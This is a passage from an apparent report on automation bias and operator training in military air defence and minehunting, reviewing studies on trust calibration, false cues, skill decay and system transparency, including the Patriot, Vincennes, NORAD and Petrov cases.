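Console training teaches people to operate the equipment, such as selecting a track or changing a radar mode. It affects whether the operator sees the evidence at all. With more console training, the supervisor on the *Vincennes* whose IFF indicator was still set to a distance near the airfield might have avoided his mistake. But an operator who can work every control may still not know when to doubt a correctly displayed label. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, complain that most Army training covers handling equipment and following procedures but leaves out the problem-solving that an air battle requires.

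Task training teaches people to find a mine or recognise an aircraft without help, which raises their own sensitivity. The table shows how much this helps when operators of different skill work with the 80%-accurate machine from the earlier worked example. It assumes that operators combine the evidence ideally and that their errors are independent of the machine's.

| Operator alone is right | Machine's errors that the operator corrects | Machine's right answers that the operator overrules | Together they are right |
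|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 69% | 19% | 3% | 81% |
| 77% | 43% | 5% | 85% |
| 84% | 62% | 5% | 89% |

An operator who can only guess cannot tell when the machine is wrong and should follow it every time. From that point, small improvements in unaided skill greatly increase how many of the machine's errors the operator catches.

Error training teaches operators when the system tends to be wrong, which changes how much weight they give each report.

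The last kind of training is practice in disagreeing, either by overruling the system or by interrupting a colleague who has accepted its answer. On the *Vincennes*, an officer called out that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain only raised a hand. The *Gettysburg* investigators wanted more "forceful backup". Such practice could get people to voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves, so that the crew checks a track or delays a shot. It helps only if the doubts are well founded, and a crew that performs poorly without the system could do harm by voicing more of them.

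Air-defence crews particularly need simulated practice because on duty they may never learn what a track really was. In a simulator, the instructor knows what each track represents and can tell them.

### Learning when the system errs

Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1997) and Masalonis and Parasuraman (1999) argued that operators should vary their trust with the circumstances. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) call this situation-specific trust in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*. The system may work very reliably in some contexts but give suspect recommendations in others, which operators learn to recognise.

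A calculation gives some idea of the possible benefit. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time in open water and 65% near the coast, with half the contacts in each. With the detector's help, an operator who is right 77% of the time alone and treats every detector answer as 80% reliable will be right on about 85% of contacts. One who adjusts that estimate for location will be right on about 87%. Near the coast, the second operator corrects 63% of the detector's errors instead of 43%, but also overrules 12% of its right answers instead of 5%.

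That gain depends on the operator recognising which situation applies. An operator who confuses the two situations more than about a quarter of the time would do better to use the average for both. A coastline is easy to see, but the conditions that cause a computer to match two tracks wrongly may not show on the screen.

Following Lee and See, Hawley and colleagues say that operators need to know how reliable the system should be, what causes its errors, and how the conditions of use lead to those errors. Knowing the causes also helps operators anticipate errors that no instructor has described. For example, operators who know that a classifier relies heavily on speed and angle of descent can expect it to have trouble with a fast jet diving towards the radar, even if nobody has shown them such a case.

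Errors have to be found before operators can be trained to expect them. Hawley and colleagues ask developers to test systems up to the limits of successful performance and to be "brutally honest" with users about the results. Tests of Patriot had exposed misclassification, but the training omitted it. Hawley and colleagues doubt that even well-prepared operators with honest information can adjust their trust to each situation, and they call for experiments on the question. In an experiment, Bagheri and Jamieson found no benefit from vague figures for two contexts, which supports that doubt only slightly.

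### Describing failures or letting trainees meet them

An instructor can tell trainees about a fault or let the system fail in front of them. Telling them is quicker and can cover more faults, but a failure they miss may be more persuasive, because they learn that the system can be wrong and that they can fail to notice.

Some evidence suggests that people stay more alert to automation failures when they keep encountering them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The finding concerns failures during use, though, and alertness learned in a simulator could fade over months of working with a system that always seems to be right.

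Telling operators how a system fails may also help. Hawley and colleagues cite Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder (2005) for the view that people can manage imperfect automation if someone warns them beforehand of the nature and source of its errors. This requires more than a general warning that the system is fallible, which is all some operators get.

Failure training could have two effects that a study should measure separately. Trainees may check more of the system's answers against other evidence, and they may follow fewer of its wrong answers. More checking does not guarantee that trainees will follow fewer wrong answers, because someone can look at the evidence and still miss the error. Suppose that an operator checks half of the system's answers and that a check reveals 43% of its errors. The operator will then follow about 78% of the wrong answers. Training that raises checking from 50%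 to 90% would greatly improve the first measure, but the operator would still follow about 61% of the wrong answers. The improvement may be smaller if the check consists of looking again at the same poor image.

Checking is also easier to measure than following wrong advice, because researchers can record it on every trial. If the aid fails only once in an experiment, each person gives a single yes-or-no result for following wrong advice. With 20 people in each group, such an experiment would miss a drop from 50% to 25% in the share of people misled more than half the time. A finding that training increased checking but had "no significant effect" on following may therefore only mean that the experiment was too small.

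The extra checks also take time. If the system is nearly always right and the operator has other work, it makes sense to check somewhat less, and training that prevents this could slow the crew without making it noticeably safer.

### When real failures are rare

Suppose a system misidentifies one track in 1,000. An operator who handles 200 tracks has about an 82% chance of seeing no errors, so most newcomers will conclude from experience on duty that the system is always right. Hawley and colleagues, citing Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2002), say that more reliable automation therefore does more damage when it fails.

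Instructors have to stage failures far more often than they happen, and trainees may then expect too many of them. If targets and non-targets are equally common, and both kinds of error are equally likely and equally harmful, an operator should overrule a system that is right 90% of the time when their own evidence favours the other answer by more than 9 to 1. For a system that is right 99.9% of the time, the threshold is 999 to 1. A Patriot crew that trained on the less reliable system and then worked with the more reliable one would hold fire too often against real missiles. Instructors could reduce this risk by telling trainees that the exercise exaggerates the failure rate, and by including scenarios where the system looks wrong but is right.

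Trainees also learn the exercises themselves. Hawley and Mares estimate that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because people recognise it and start to tailor their responses to it. They advise against simply replaying the Patriot errors of 2003, which were examples of a larger class of surprises. Rehearsing one anomaly until it is routine just teaches a crew another drill. Undiscovered faults cannot be simulated, which is a good reason to teach general signs of trouble, such as a label that does not fit the track's speed or origin.

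### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues collected some of the few experimental data on automation bias in a military group. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to take a survey, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from an earlier survey in nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

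Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person saw ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds each, with some features partly or wholly hidden. They gave an answer, received advice in about eight rounds out of nine, and could then keep their answer or change it. Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

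The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which a participant could verify the answer by eye.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

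The 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they also count rounds with right advice, where nobody could make this error. The adjusted rates come from a statistical model that uses only the wrong-advice rounds and accounts for sex, age, practice score, and background in and attitudes towards AI. The cadets clearly followed wrong advice less often than the public, as the 95% confidence intervals (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public) do not overlap.

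The figures for rejecting right advice, 44% and 45%, need more caution because they almost certainly include people whose first answer was already right and who sensibly kept it. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but 516 and 1,592 are about the numbers one would expect for all the easier rounds with AI advice. The advice should have been right in about half of those rounds, or 258 for the cadets. If the cadets had really rejected contrary advice in 229 of those 258, their first answers would have been wrong at least 89% of the time, on a two-choice task that they got right 77% of the time in practice.

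A fairer measure would count only rounds in which a person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, the cadets had about 59 such rounds and changed to the right answer in roughly 29, so they rejected right advice about half the time. The same calculation for the public gives a rejection rate of about 80%. Both estimates are uncertain, because accuracy may have changed after practice and the split between right and wrong advice is approximate. Even so, they show that the nearly equal percentages in the table do not establish Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that the groups were equally averse to the algorithm.

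### Did training make the difference?

Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. The academy selects its students, and those who apply may already differ in how they treat advice. The surveys took place in 2022 and 2025, and the use of AI tools spread in between. The cadets all attended one American institution, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The cadets were also more often male (72% against 43%) and more often had a scientific or technical education (59% against 36%).

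Kahn and colleagues defend the three-year gap by arguing that recognising an aircraft by its shape doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and that most people's understanding of AI had probably changed little. The first point is reasonable, but the second is harder to accept for university students under 26, and they themselves attribute some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background to greater exposure since 2022.

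The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice they were right 77% of the time, against 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser that has supposedly had extensive testing, whereas someone who can see that the tail has the wrong shape has good reason not to. The two groups could have trusted the AI equally and still behaved as they did. (The public also had fewer right answers to abandon. If practice accuracy carried over, wrong advice overturned about 35% of the public's right first answers and 10% of the cadets', so the real gap was probably wider than the table suggests.)

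The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five two-choice rounds measure skill poorly. A person who is right 77% of the time will score three out of five or lower almost a third of the time. Adjusting for these scores therefore removes only part of the difference in skill, and some of what remains will look like an effect of belonging to West Point.

In the model, people's AI background made no significant difference to whether they followed wrong advice, and neither did their attitudes to AI. This gives no support to the idea that education about AI makes people less likely to follow wrong advice. However, the model tested for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed one that rises and then falls.

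One result fits the training explanation better. Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6%), and it mattered little whether the adviser was human. The public hardly distinguished the two descriptions (11.7% and 11.4%). West Point says it teaches cadets to pay attention to testing. These percentages do not match the paper's summary tables, in which cadets changed 14% of their answers after advice and the public 23%, so the contrast is safer to use than the percentages. Paying attention to the description was reasonable, but it could not improve anyone's score because the description did not reflect the adviser's actual accuracy in this experiment.

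Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the difference. A stronger study would randomly assign cadets to receive the relevant instruction before or after the test, and would record what they look at. The West Point survey measured changed answers, so it cannot distinguish cadets who checked the aircraft again from those who stuck to their first view. It also did not test whether people miss an event when the system reports nothing.

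### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from a survey that Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024, covering 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and city-dwellers in China and Russia. According to Kahn and colleagues, automation bias in the survey followed a curve like the one associated with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners who have learned a little become overconfident. People with slight knowledge or experience of AI could be more prone to follow its wrong advice than people with none, while those with a stronger background were better calibrated.

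This suggests a risk in short AI-awareness courses. An hour on what neural networks can do may raise an operator's trust before it gives them any ability to recognise an error. But the survey compared people who already differed in background, and did not give anyone a course. Few respondents knew much, too: only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. (The overall measure of background also included experience of using AI and familiarity with the subject, so the upper end of the curve rests on more than those 25 people.)

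Course planners could easily test for this effect by giving trainees a mix of right and wrong advice before and after the course. A questionnaire asking whether trainees now feel confident with AI would be misleading if the curve is real.

### Proposals for air-defence crews

Patriot operators supervise automated processes more than they perform the work themselves. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) define the job as understanding the system in relation to the mission, setting it up accordingly, interpreting its displays, responding, and adapting when conditions change.

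Hawley and Mares propose two stages of training. Crews first acquire routine expertise by practising ordinary air battles until they are competent. They then develop adaptive expertise through increasingly unfamiliar and difficult scenarios that include surprises. An expert watches closely and explains afterwards why each decision was right or wrong. The hardest thing to learn is when to stop following the routine and start thinking, since a misclassified aircraft may at first look like an ordinary engagement.

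They fitted this plan to one Patriot battalion's existing programme. The battalion expected new soldiers to master basic skills within 90 days, qualify as part of a crew within 180 and complete advanced certification within 270. Experts whom Hawley's team interviewed often called the 180-day certificate a "learners permit". Hawley and Mares think even 270 days is too short, citing a rule of thumb that expertise in a complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice.

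Hawley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that an American officer could qualify to control a Patriot fire unit after about eight months, and an enlisted assistant after about nine. More than half of the assistant's initial course dealt with maintenance. An Israeli officer, by contrast, needed at least 31 months of training and unit service, and an American en-route air traffic controller needed 28 to 40 months. The Israeli programme included regular practical examinations, and anyone who failed one came off alert duty. The American course was short by comparison, but Hawley and colleagues do not claim that the longer programmes were the right length, and they give no error rates to show whether the extra months reduced mistakes.

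Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked each to rank eight problems by how badly they could damage a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works came first, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias came second from last, with 3.0. Many said the Army's emphasis on this danger had ensured they would not simply accept the system's recommendation to fire.

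That is weak evidence that they would not, because people who have accepted wrong advice without noticing will not report the problem. A Patriot crew of 2003 might have given the same answer. Warrant officers, who specialise in the system, tended to worry more about automation bias than the others did, though the groups were too small for a reliable comparison. Some experienced soldiers also pointed out that crews can rely too much on the system in ways unrelated to the final decision to fire. For example, an operator who does not know how a maintenance fault affects the radar may accept a degraded picture as a complete one.

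From the interviews, Drzymala and colleagues derived seven proposals:

- Develop standard measures of supervisory skill, in addition to scoring whether the crew hit the missile or spared the friendly aircraft.
- Teach why the system behaves as it does, including its limitations.
- Teach early how the crew, the system and the higher command posts fit together.
- Use discussion exercises away from the console to work through the later consequences of an action.
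- Teach crews how to share work and check one another, instead of leaving them to discover it by trial and error.
- Teach which data and messages crews need to keep track of the situation.
- Train operators in one another's roles before deployment.

Most of these proposals would improve operators' understanding and teamwork, but only some directly address recognising a wrong classification. Drzymala and colleagues did not test any of them. Hawley and Mares offer guidance to commanders, also without a controlled trial. The unit that trained for the 2006 software test performed poorly, which is a reason to change the existing training but not evidence that the proposed replacement works.

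Crew coordination training has better support, though from outside air defence. Hawley and Mares cite a 1995 study of Army aircrews by Grubb, Simon and colleagues, in which coordination training improved performance about as much as keeping the same people together. Flying a helicopter with a colleague is quite different from challenging a missile system's classification with ten seconds left, so the training would need to be tested on air-defence crews.

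Such a trial could randomly assign crews to the usual drills or the new scenarios, then test both groups on air battles that neither had seen. The test should include both enemy missiles that the system classifies correctly and friendly aircraft that it misclassifies. Without the missiles, a crew could get a perfect score by never firing.

Simulators may not be able to prepare operators for long, uneventful watches. Patriot operators typically work periods of 12 to 24 hours when deployed, and Drzymala and colleagues note that staying attentive for that long when little happens is hard to practise outside deployment. An hour-long exercise in which everyone knows that something will happen doesn't reproduce the conditions under which people stop checking.

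### Losing the skill to do it unaided

Crews can become worse at a task because the machine does it for them. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) named losing skill and losing track of the situation as the two main problems of moving people from direct control to supervision. In *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014) still listed skill decay among the three main concerns in research on Patriot training. They thought frequent wartime practice might limit errors of judgement, but noted that peacetime training often fails to reach that level.

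In the earlier table, if an operator's unaided accuracy falls from 77% to 69%, the share of the machine's errors that they can correct falls from 43% to 19%. Yet the combined accuracy of operator and machine drops only from about 85% to 81%, so a commander who looks at total scores may not notice how few of the machine's errors the operator can still correct. With a better machine, the drop in combined accuracy would be smaller and even easier to miss.

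Newcomers, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. In a manual system people can start with easy tasks and move on to harder ones, but an automated system may do all the easy ones itself. In their 2006 report, Hawley and colleagues ask whether trainees should therefore start on less automated equipment, and leave the question to future experiments. If so, a training device that faithfully copies the operational console would be the wrong equipment to start on.

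Practising without the aid could preserve operators' skill, but it takes hours from other training, and an air-defence crew cannot safely do it in combat. In a simulator, instructors could safely switch off the classification labels for some sessions and score the operators' own judgements. The scores would also show how far the unit can rely on operators to catch the aid's errors. None of the Patriot reports measures how quickly this skill deteriorates, so the unit would have to guess at first how often to hold refresher sessions, and could then use the scores to adjust the schedule.

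The psychologist Gary Klein, whom Hawley and colleagues cite, argues that automation can prevent even experts from using their expertise when it filters out the cues they rely on. An operator who has spent months learning to recognise a diving jet from its radar data will gain little from that training if the console displays only a symbol marked "missile".

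## What changes when operators can look at the underlying sensor data?

Researchers call a system transparent when it lets operators see past its output, but they use the word in two senses. Lehman (2019), in *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, distinguishes "seeing through" a system to the target from "seeing into" the system itself.

An operator who sees through the automation can examine evidence about the object itself. This may be the return or image the software used to make the detection, or data from a second sensor, such as a camera pointed at a radar contact. An operator who sees into the automation can read an explanation of how the software reached its result, for example that it labelled a track "missile" because of the track's speed and angle of descent.

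A system's explanation of a detection can expose an error if the operator knows that one of the stated reasons is false. But it contains no new evidence about the object, since everything in it has passed through the algorithm that produced the detection. If the software has wrongly joined two aircraft into one track, the explanation will give the speed of the joined track. The raw radar return or a second radar might show two separate aircraft.

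### Two false missile warnings

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Staff checked the satellites and radars that should have detected the launches, and none had. A training scenario had entered the live warning computers.

The error had entered the system after the sensors, so the sensor data were still correct, and anyone who checked them could show that the display was wrong. A more detailed explanation from the warning computers would not have helped, because they were processing the false data correctly.

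On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more to a warning centre near Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and Petrov reported the alert as false. The usual explanation is that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. Someone studying the satellite data might have recognised a reflection, but radar was a better check because sunlight does not affect it in the same way.

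At first, though, the lack of radar detections was only weak evidence that there were no missiles. A ground radar cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon, several minutes after launch, so until then the radar would show nothing whether or not there was an attack. Once the missiles should have come into view, a lack of detections becomes strong evidence that there are none. An operator who consults a second sensor therefore needs to know whether it could have detected the object yet.

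Petrov later said that he had also doubted the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new satellite system. He could have had both doubts without access to radar data. We know about his thinking mainly from interviews he gave years later, so it is hard to say how much the lack of radar confirmation influenced him.

### How often people check an alarm

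Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, measured how people respond to alarms when they can look at the evidence. These are the chemical-plant experiments that include the one on the cry-wolf effect described earlier. In them, 256 students watched containers pass a quality monitor while doing sums elsewhere on the screen. When a red light signalled a fault, the student could send the container for rework or let it pass. The monitor had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The share of its alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on the group.

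In three of the four experiments, students could check an alarm against data that always showed whether it was correct, but they had to interrupt their arithmetic task to do so.

| What students could do | Most common response when 10% of alarms were true | When 70% were true | When 90% were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | Ignore | Act | Act |
| Check in about 8 seconds | Check | Check | Act without checking |
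| Check in about 14 seconds | Check | Check | Act without checking |
| Check as in the second row, but with a third task to do | Ignore | Act without checking | Act without checking |

Access to the data nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect when arithmetic was the students' only other task. Without access, 16 of the 35 students who had true alarms half the time or less ignored more than 90% of all their alarms. With the shorter check, no one in the groups where 10% or 30% of alarms were true ignored that many.

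The students who could check the alarms made better decisions when the alarms were less reliable. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, but to 82% when 70% were true and 87% when 90% were true. With 90% true alarms, they would have done slightly better by acting on every one. Access therefore protected them least against occasional false alarms from a system that was usually right. This is worrying for air defence, where a crew may see many correct classifications before the system mistakes an aircraft for a missile.

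The students probably checked poor alarms more than was worthwhile. They gained two points for each correct decision about a container, lost two for each error, and earned 1.5 for each correct sum. In the 10% group, about 42 of every 100 containers set off the alarm, and only about four of those alarms were true. Checking all 42 instead of ignoring them could avoid four errors, a gain of about 17 points. But in the groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, students who could check completed about 14 fewer sums on average than those who could not, a loss of 21 points. (This compares two experiments with different students, and averages three groups, so the balance is approximate.)

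Manzey and colleagues suggest that students may have thought a missed fault was worse than needless rework, even though both cost the same in the experiment. A missed fault might actually be worse in a real plant.

### What a check costs and what it is worth

Nearly doubling the time a check took reduced checking only slightly, but adding a third task reduced it much more. When 10% of alarms were true, students with three tasks ignored most of them, as if they had no access to the underlying data. They also checked less often when the monitor showed a green light, meaning no alarm. Among students whose green lights were right 93% of the time, the share they checked fell from about 40% with two tasks to about 9% with three.

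An eight-second check would have taken most of the time available to the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado. A crew with several tracks to judge might not have time for even one check. Adding a button that opens the raw data may therefore achieve little unless someone on the crew has time to examine the data.

Whether to press it depends on the harm that each error would do. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is true, *M* the harm from ignoring a true alarm and *F* the harm from acting on a false one. Without a check, the operator should choose the action with the smaller expected harm. A check that gives a certain answer is then worth making if its cost, *C*, is small enough:

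*C* < the smaller of *pM* and (1 − *p*)*F*

In the earlier minehunting example, 16% of reports were true. Suppose a missed mine does as much harm as 100 unnecessary dives. Without checking the sensor data, the operator should send a diver to every reported contact, so a perfect check can save at most the unnecessary dives, about 0.84 per report.

A check is worth less when its result is less certain, and worth nothing if it couldn't change the operator's decision. In this example, a second look at the sonar image would justify cancelling the dive only if what the operator saw was at least 19 times as likely to come from a harmless object as from a mine. If the image is too poor to provide evidence that strong, studying it delays the diver without changing the decision.

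Manzey and colleagues recommend giving operators binding instructions to respond to every alarm when nobody can check the alarms and a miss would do much more harm than a false alarm. Airline pilots have such instructions for collision-avoidance commands to climb or descend. An air-defence crew could follow the same rule for a harmless first response, such as querying the aircraft again, but not for firing, because firing on a false alarm may kill people.

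### What a sonar operator sees

A sidescan sonar sends pulses of sound to either side as a ship tows it above the seabed. Each pulse produces a thin strip of echoes, and software lines up successive strips to form an image. An object standing on the bottom usually returns a bright echo and keeps the sound from reaching the seabed behind it, leaving a dark shadow.

The shadow carries evidence that the label "mine" does not. On a flat seabed, similar triangles give the object's height:

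height = sonar's height above the seabed × shadow length / distance to the far end of the shadow

If the sonar is 10 metres above the bottom and an object's shadow extends from 40 to 45 metres away, measured horizontally, the object is about 1.1 metres tall. If the shadow started at the same distance but was only 40 centimetres long, the object would be about 10 centimetres tall. An operator looking for a metre-high mine would then have reason to doubt the detection, though the mine might be partly buried.

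Passive sonar listens without sending a pulse. One common display plots the direction of sound across the screen and time down it, so a ship appears as a line. Another plots frequency instead of direction, and engines or other rotating machinery appear as steady lines. When the lines of two ships cross, an operator who can see the display may notice that the software has started following the wrong one. The track symbol alone would not show the mistake. But neither display gives a ship's distance directly, so operators infer it, often from how the direction of the sound changes as their own vessel manoeuvres.

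Operators therefore have to learn how an object's echo and shadow change with its orientation, how the sonar's settings change the image, and which patterns come from fish, boulders or the equipment. Practice can help quickly on a narrow task. The untrained adults in the experiment by Knocton and colleagues soon became better at finding synthetic mines, but their progress is weak evidence of how long it takes to learn to search a real seabed.

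Even a well-trained operator cannot recover evidence that the sensor did not record. If mud hides a mine's shadow, the shadow is missing from the image that both the operator and the software use. A second pass from another direction may then be more useful than a longer look at the first image.

### When false cues mislead people who can see the whole image

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) tested more directly what happens when an operator can inspect the image but the machine points to the wrong place. Twelve people viewed images of the ground made by an F-15E's radar. Every image contained a mobile missile launcher, a similar-looking truck and a communications van, and the observers had to click on the launcher.

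Observers saw each of 180 images once without help and once with four boxes drawn by a detection algorithm. In a third of the images, all four boxes marked background. In the rest, one box marked the launcher, another marked the similar truck, and sometimes a third marked the van. Observers could switch the boxes off and could choose a point outside them.

| Boxes on the image | Open ground | Beside a line of trees | Among scattered trees | All sites |
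|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| Four, all on background | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| Launcher and truck marked | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| All three vehicles marked | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

The table gives the share of correct clicks. Overall, observers were right equally often with and without boxes. When every box was wrong, they scored significantly lower than their average without help, even though they could see the full image. Among scattered trees they also took longer, averaging 14.5 seconds for a correct answer, compared with 8.6 without boxes.

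See and colleagues conclude that wholly false cues left observers worse off than no aid. The comparison is weaker than it looks. They had not planned it, and the score without boxes covers all the images, while the score with false boxes covers only a third of them. The algorithm may have failed on images that were also hard for people. The open-ground results suggest that the sets did differ, since observers were right every time with false boxes and only 86% of the time with all three vehicles marked. The researchers had also shown each set without boxes, so comparing each set with itself would have been fairer. (Their measure of observers' sensitivity did not differ significantly between false boxes and no boxes.)

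Observers were also more confident with boxes, averaging 4.4 on a six-point scale compared with 4.1 without, although they were no more accurate. With wholly false boxes, the average was 3.9. They seem either to have noticed that something was wrong in those images or to have found them hard, but they could not always find the launcher.

The number of false cues also affects how much an automatic aid helps. In a 1986 radar study by Jauer and others, which See and colleagues review, people working alone found targets with a probability of 0.67. The probability rose to 0.90 with an aid that produced one false cue per image, but was still 0.67 when the aid produced three.

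### Looking only where the machine points

Correct cues can also cause people to miss things. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that cues helped people detect expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones in the same scene. In this effect, called attentional tunnelling, operators have access to all the evidence but look mainly at the cued areas.

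Yeh also found that people noticed more of the unexpected targets near a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable, perhaps because an unreliable cue leaves the operator more inclined to search the rest of the scene. Making cues less reliable is not a solution, because it also makes them less useful for the targets they mark. Yeh and Wickens studied the problem in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001) with 16 military personnel, who flew a simulated uninhabited aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets, some of them marked by cues that were 100% or 75% reliable.

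A cue on the wrong object may do more harm than a missing cue. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018), 140 students and online workers searched pictures of grassland for tanks, with no time limit. The system marked possible tanks with icons. For some participants it erred by leaving tanks unmarked, and for others by placing icons above houses. The false icons hurt performance more, and both kinds of error hurt it more when the objects were far away.

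Monfort and colleagues matched the two groups on the number of errors but not the number of tanks. At 25% reliability, the group with missing icons had 36 tanks to find and the group with false icons had nine, so the searches differed in more than the kind of error. Participants' ratings of trust and workload changed less than their performance did. They may not have realised how much the bad cues were affecting them, and a commander who asked only whether operators trusted the system could miss the problem.

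An aid that misses many targets can still be useful. Monfort and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by de Visser and Parasuraman in which a system that missed up to 70% of targets improved people's search. Each target it found was one fewer for the person to look for. This helps only if the operator keeps searching for the others.

### When the object is hard to see

Soldiers in a virtual-reality experiment relied more on the machine's judgement when they could see less for themselves. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) reports the experiment, with 29 active-duty soldiers in the analysis. Participants watched a figure walk towards them from 50 or 75 metres away and decided from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. The figure had either a plain box around it or a box with the machine's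 estimate of the threat, shown as a bar or a row of ten dots.

When the camouflage was unmixed and the figure started nearby, soldiers were cautious about answering "enemy". About 10% of those answers were wrong with either the plain box or the bar, and 5% with the dots. When the figure started farther away, about 18% of "enemy" answers were wrong with the plain box, 39% with the bar and 33% with the dots.

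These estimates come from a statistical model and have wide margins of error. Gardony and colleagues tested whether soldiers were more accurate when they answered "enemy" than when they answered "friend". For distant figures, that difference disappeared when the threat estimate was on screen. They did not report a direct test of the rise from 18% to 33% or 39%.

The researchers interpret the result as greater trust in the machine when the figure was hard to see, but they measured answers, so "greater reliance" is the safer description. Relying more on an aid can be right when one's own evidence is poor. However, the simulated threat estimate was also less accurate when the figure was far away, so the soldiers had no better source when they most needed one. There was little evidence that the estimate reduced errors overall.

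The machine's label might also change what an operator sees in the data. An ideal operator can change their criterion after a label and still treat the image as separate evidence. But an operator who has read "missile" may notice the features that fit a missile and overlook the rest. The large screen on the *Vincennes* showed a similar label, "F-14", beside the airliner's track. If an operator influenced this way then says that the radar data confirm the label, part of the apparent confirmation comes from the label itself.

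None of these experiments separates that effect from a change of criterion. Researchers could separate them by having some operators record a judgement of the raw data before seeing the label, then comparing them with operators who see both at once. A crew with enough time could also judge the data before seeing the label. A ten-second engagement is probably too short for this, although a second operator could examine the data without seeing the label while the first handles the weapon.

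### Reading the system's reasons

Many experiments on transparency give people an explanation of the automation rather than access to its sensor data. A common scheme, which Chen and colleagues developed in 2014, distinguishes information about what the system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. For a ship's target classifier, these might be the target's current label, the features used to assign it, and the target's predicted course.

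*Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) describes a 2014 target-classification study by Helldin. Participants worked without support, with a proposed classification, or with the proposal and its reasoning. More transparency improved performance, but people took longer to decide and reported more workload. Those shown the reasoning also had much more information to read, and participants thought further training would make them faster and more accurate.

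More detail does not always help operators, even when it is all relevant. See and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Entin, Entin and Serfaty, in which an aid marked possible targets in simulated sensor images. The aid could also show the closest matching target type, that match with a confidence rating, or the three closest matches in order. When the aid wrongly marked 10% of non-targets, people did best with three matches. When it wrongly marked 40%, three matches were the least helpful format. The alternatives may have helped people correct a good aid's occasional errors, but given them several wrong possibilities to consider when the aid was poor.

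A later and larger line of work concerns operators who manage several uninhabited vehicles. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), participants used automated advice to choose the best vehicle for each mission. Transparency helped them use the advice more accurately, but information about the automation's confidence did not. One risk, according to the article, is that transparency can make people more inclined to agree with advice.

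An explanation can help operators use advice more accurately, or it can just make them agree with it more often. An operator who gets better at telling right advice from wrong has improved in sensitivity. If the explanation only makes the operator readier to accept all advice, the criterion has changed but sensitivity has not, and the operator will accept more wrong advice too. Chan cites a study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami in which explaining why a system had acted raised people's understanding, trust and acceptance of its actions, though higher acceptance is a benefit only when the actions are right.

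An operator choosing a vehicle may know that one is short of fuel or that a route has closed, and so may spot a mistake in the system's reasons. A sonar operator whose only information is the classifier's explanation has much less to check it against. Results from vehicle management may therefore overstate how much an explanation alone would help with detection.

Explanations also take time to read. In Lehman's experiment, participants could hand over part of a simulated surveillance task to automation that gave them varying amounts of information about itself. Participants trusted the automation more when it was more reliable, but greater transparency changed neither their trust nor how often or how quickly they handed over the task. Lehman suggests they were too busy to use anything beyond the recommendation. Participants were also reluctant to give up control, even when keeping it meant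 running out of time, so a more useful explanation might not have made a difference.

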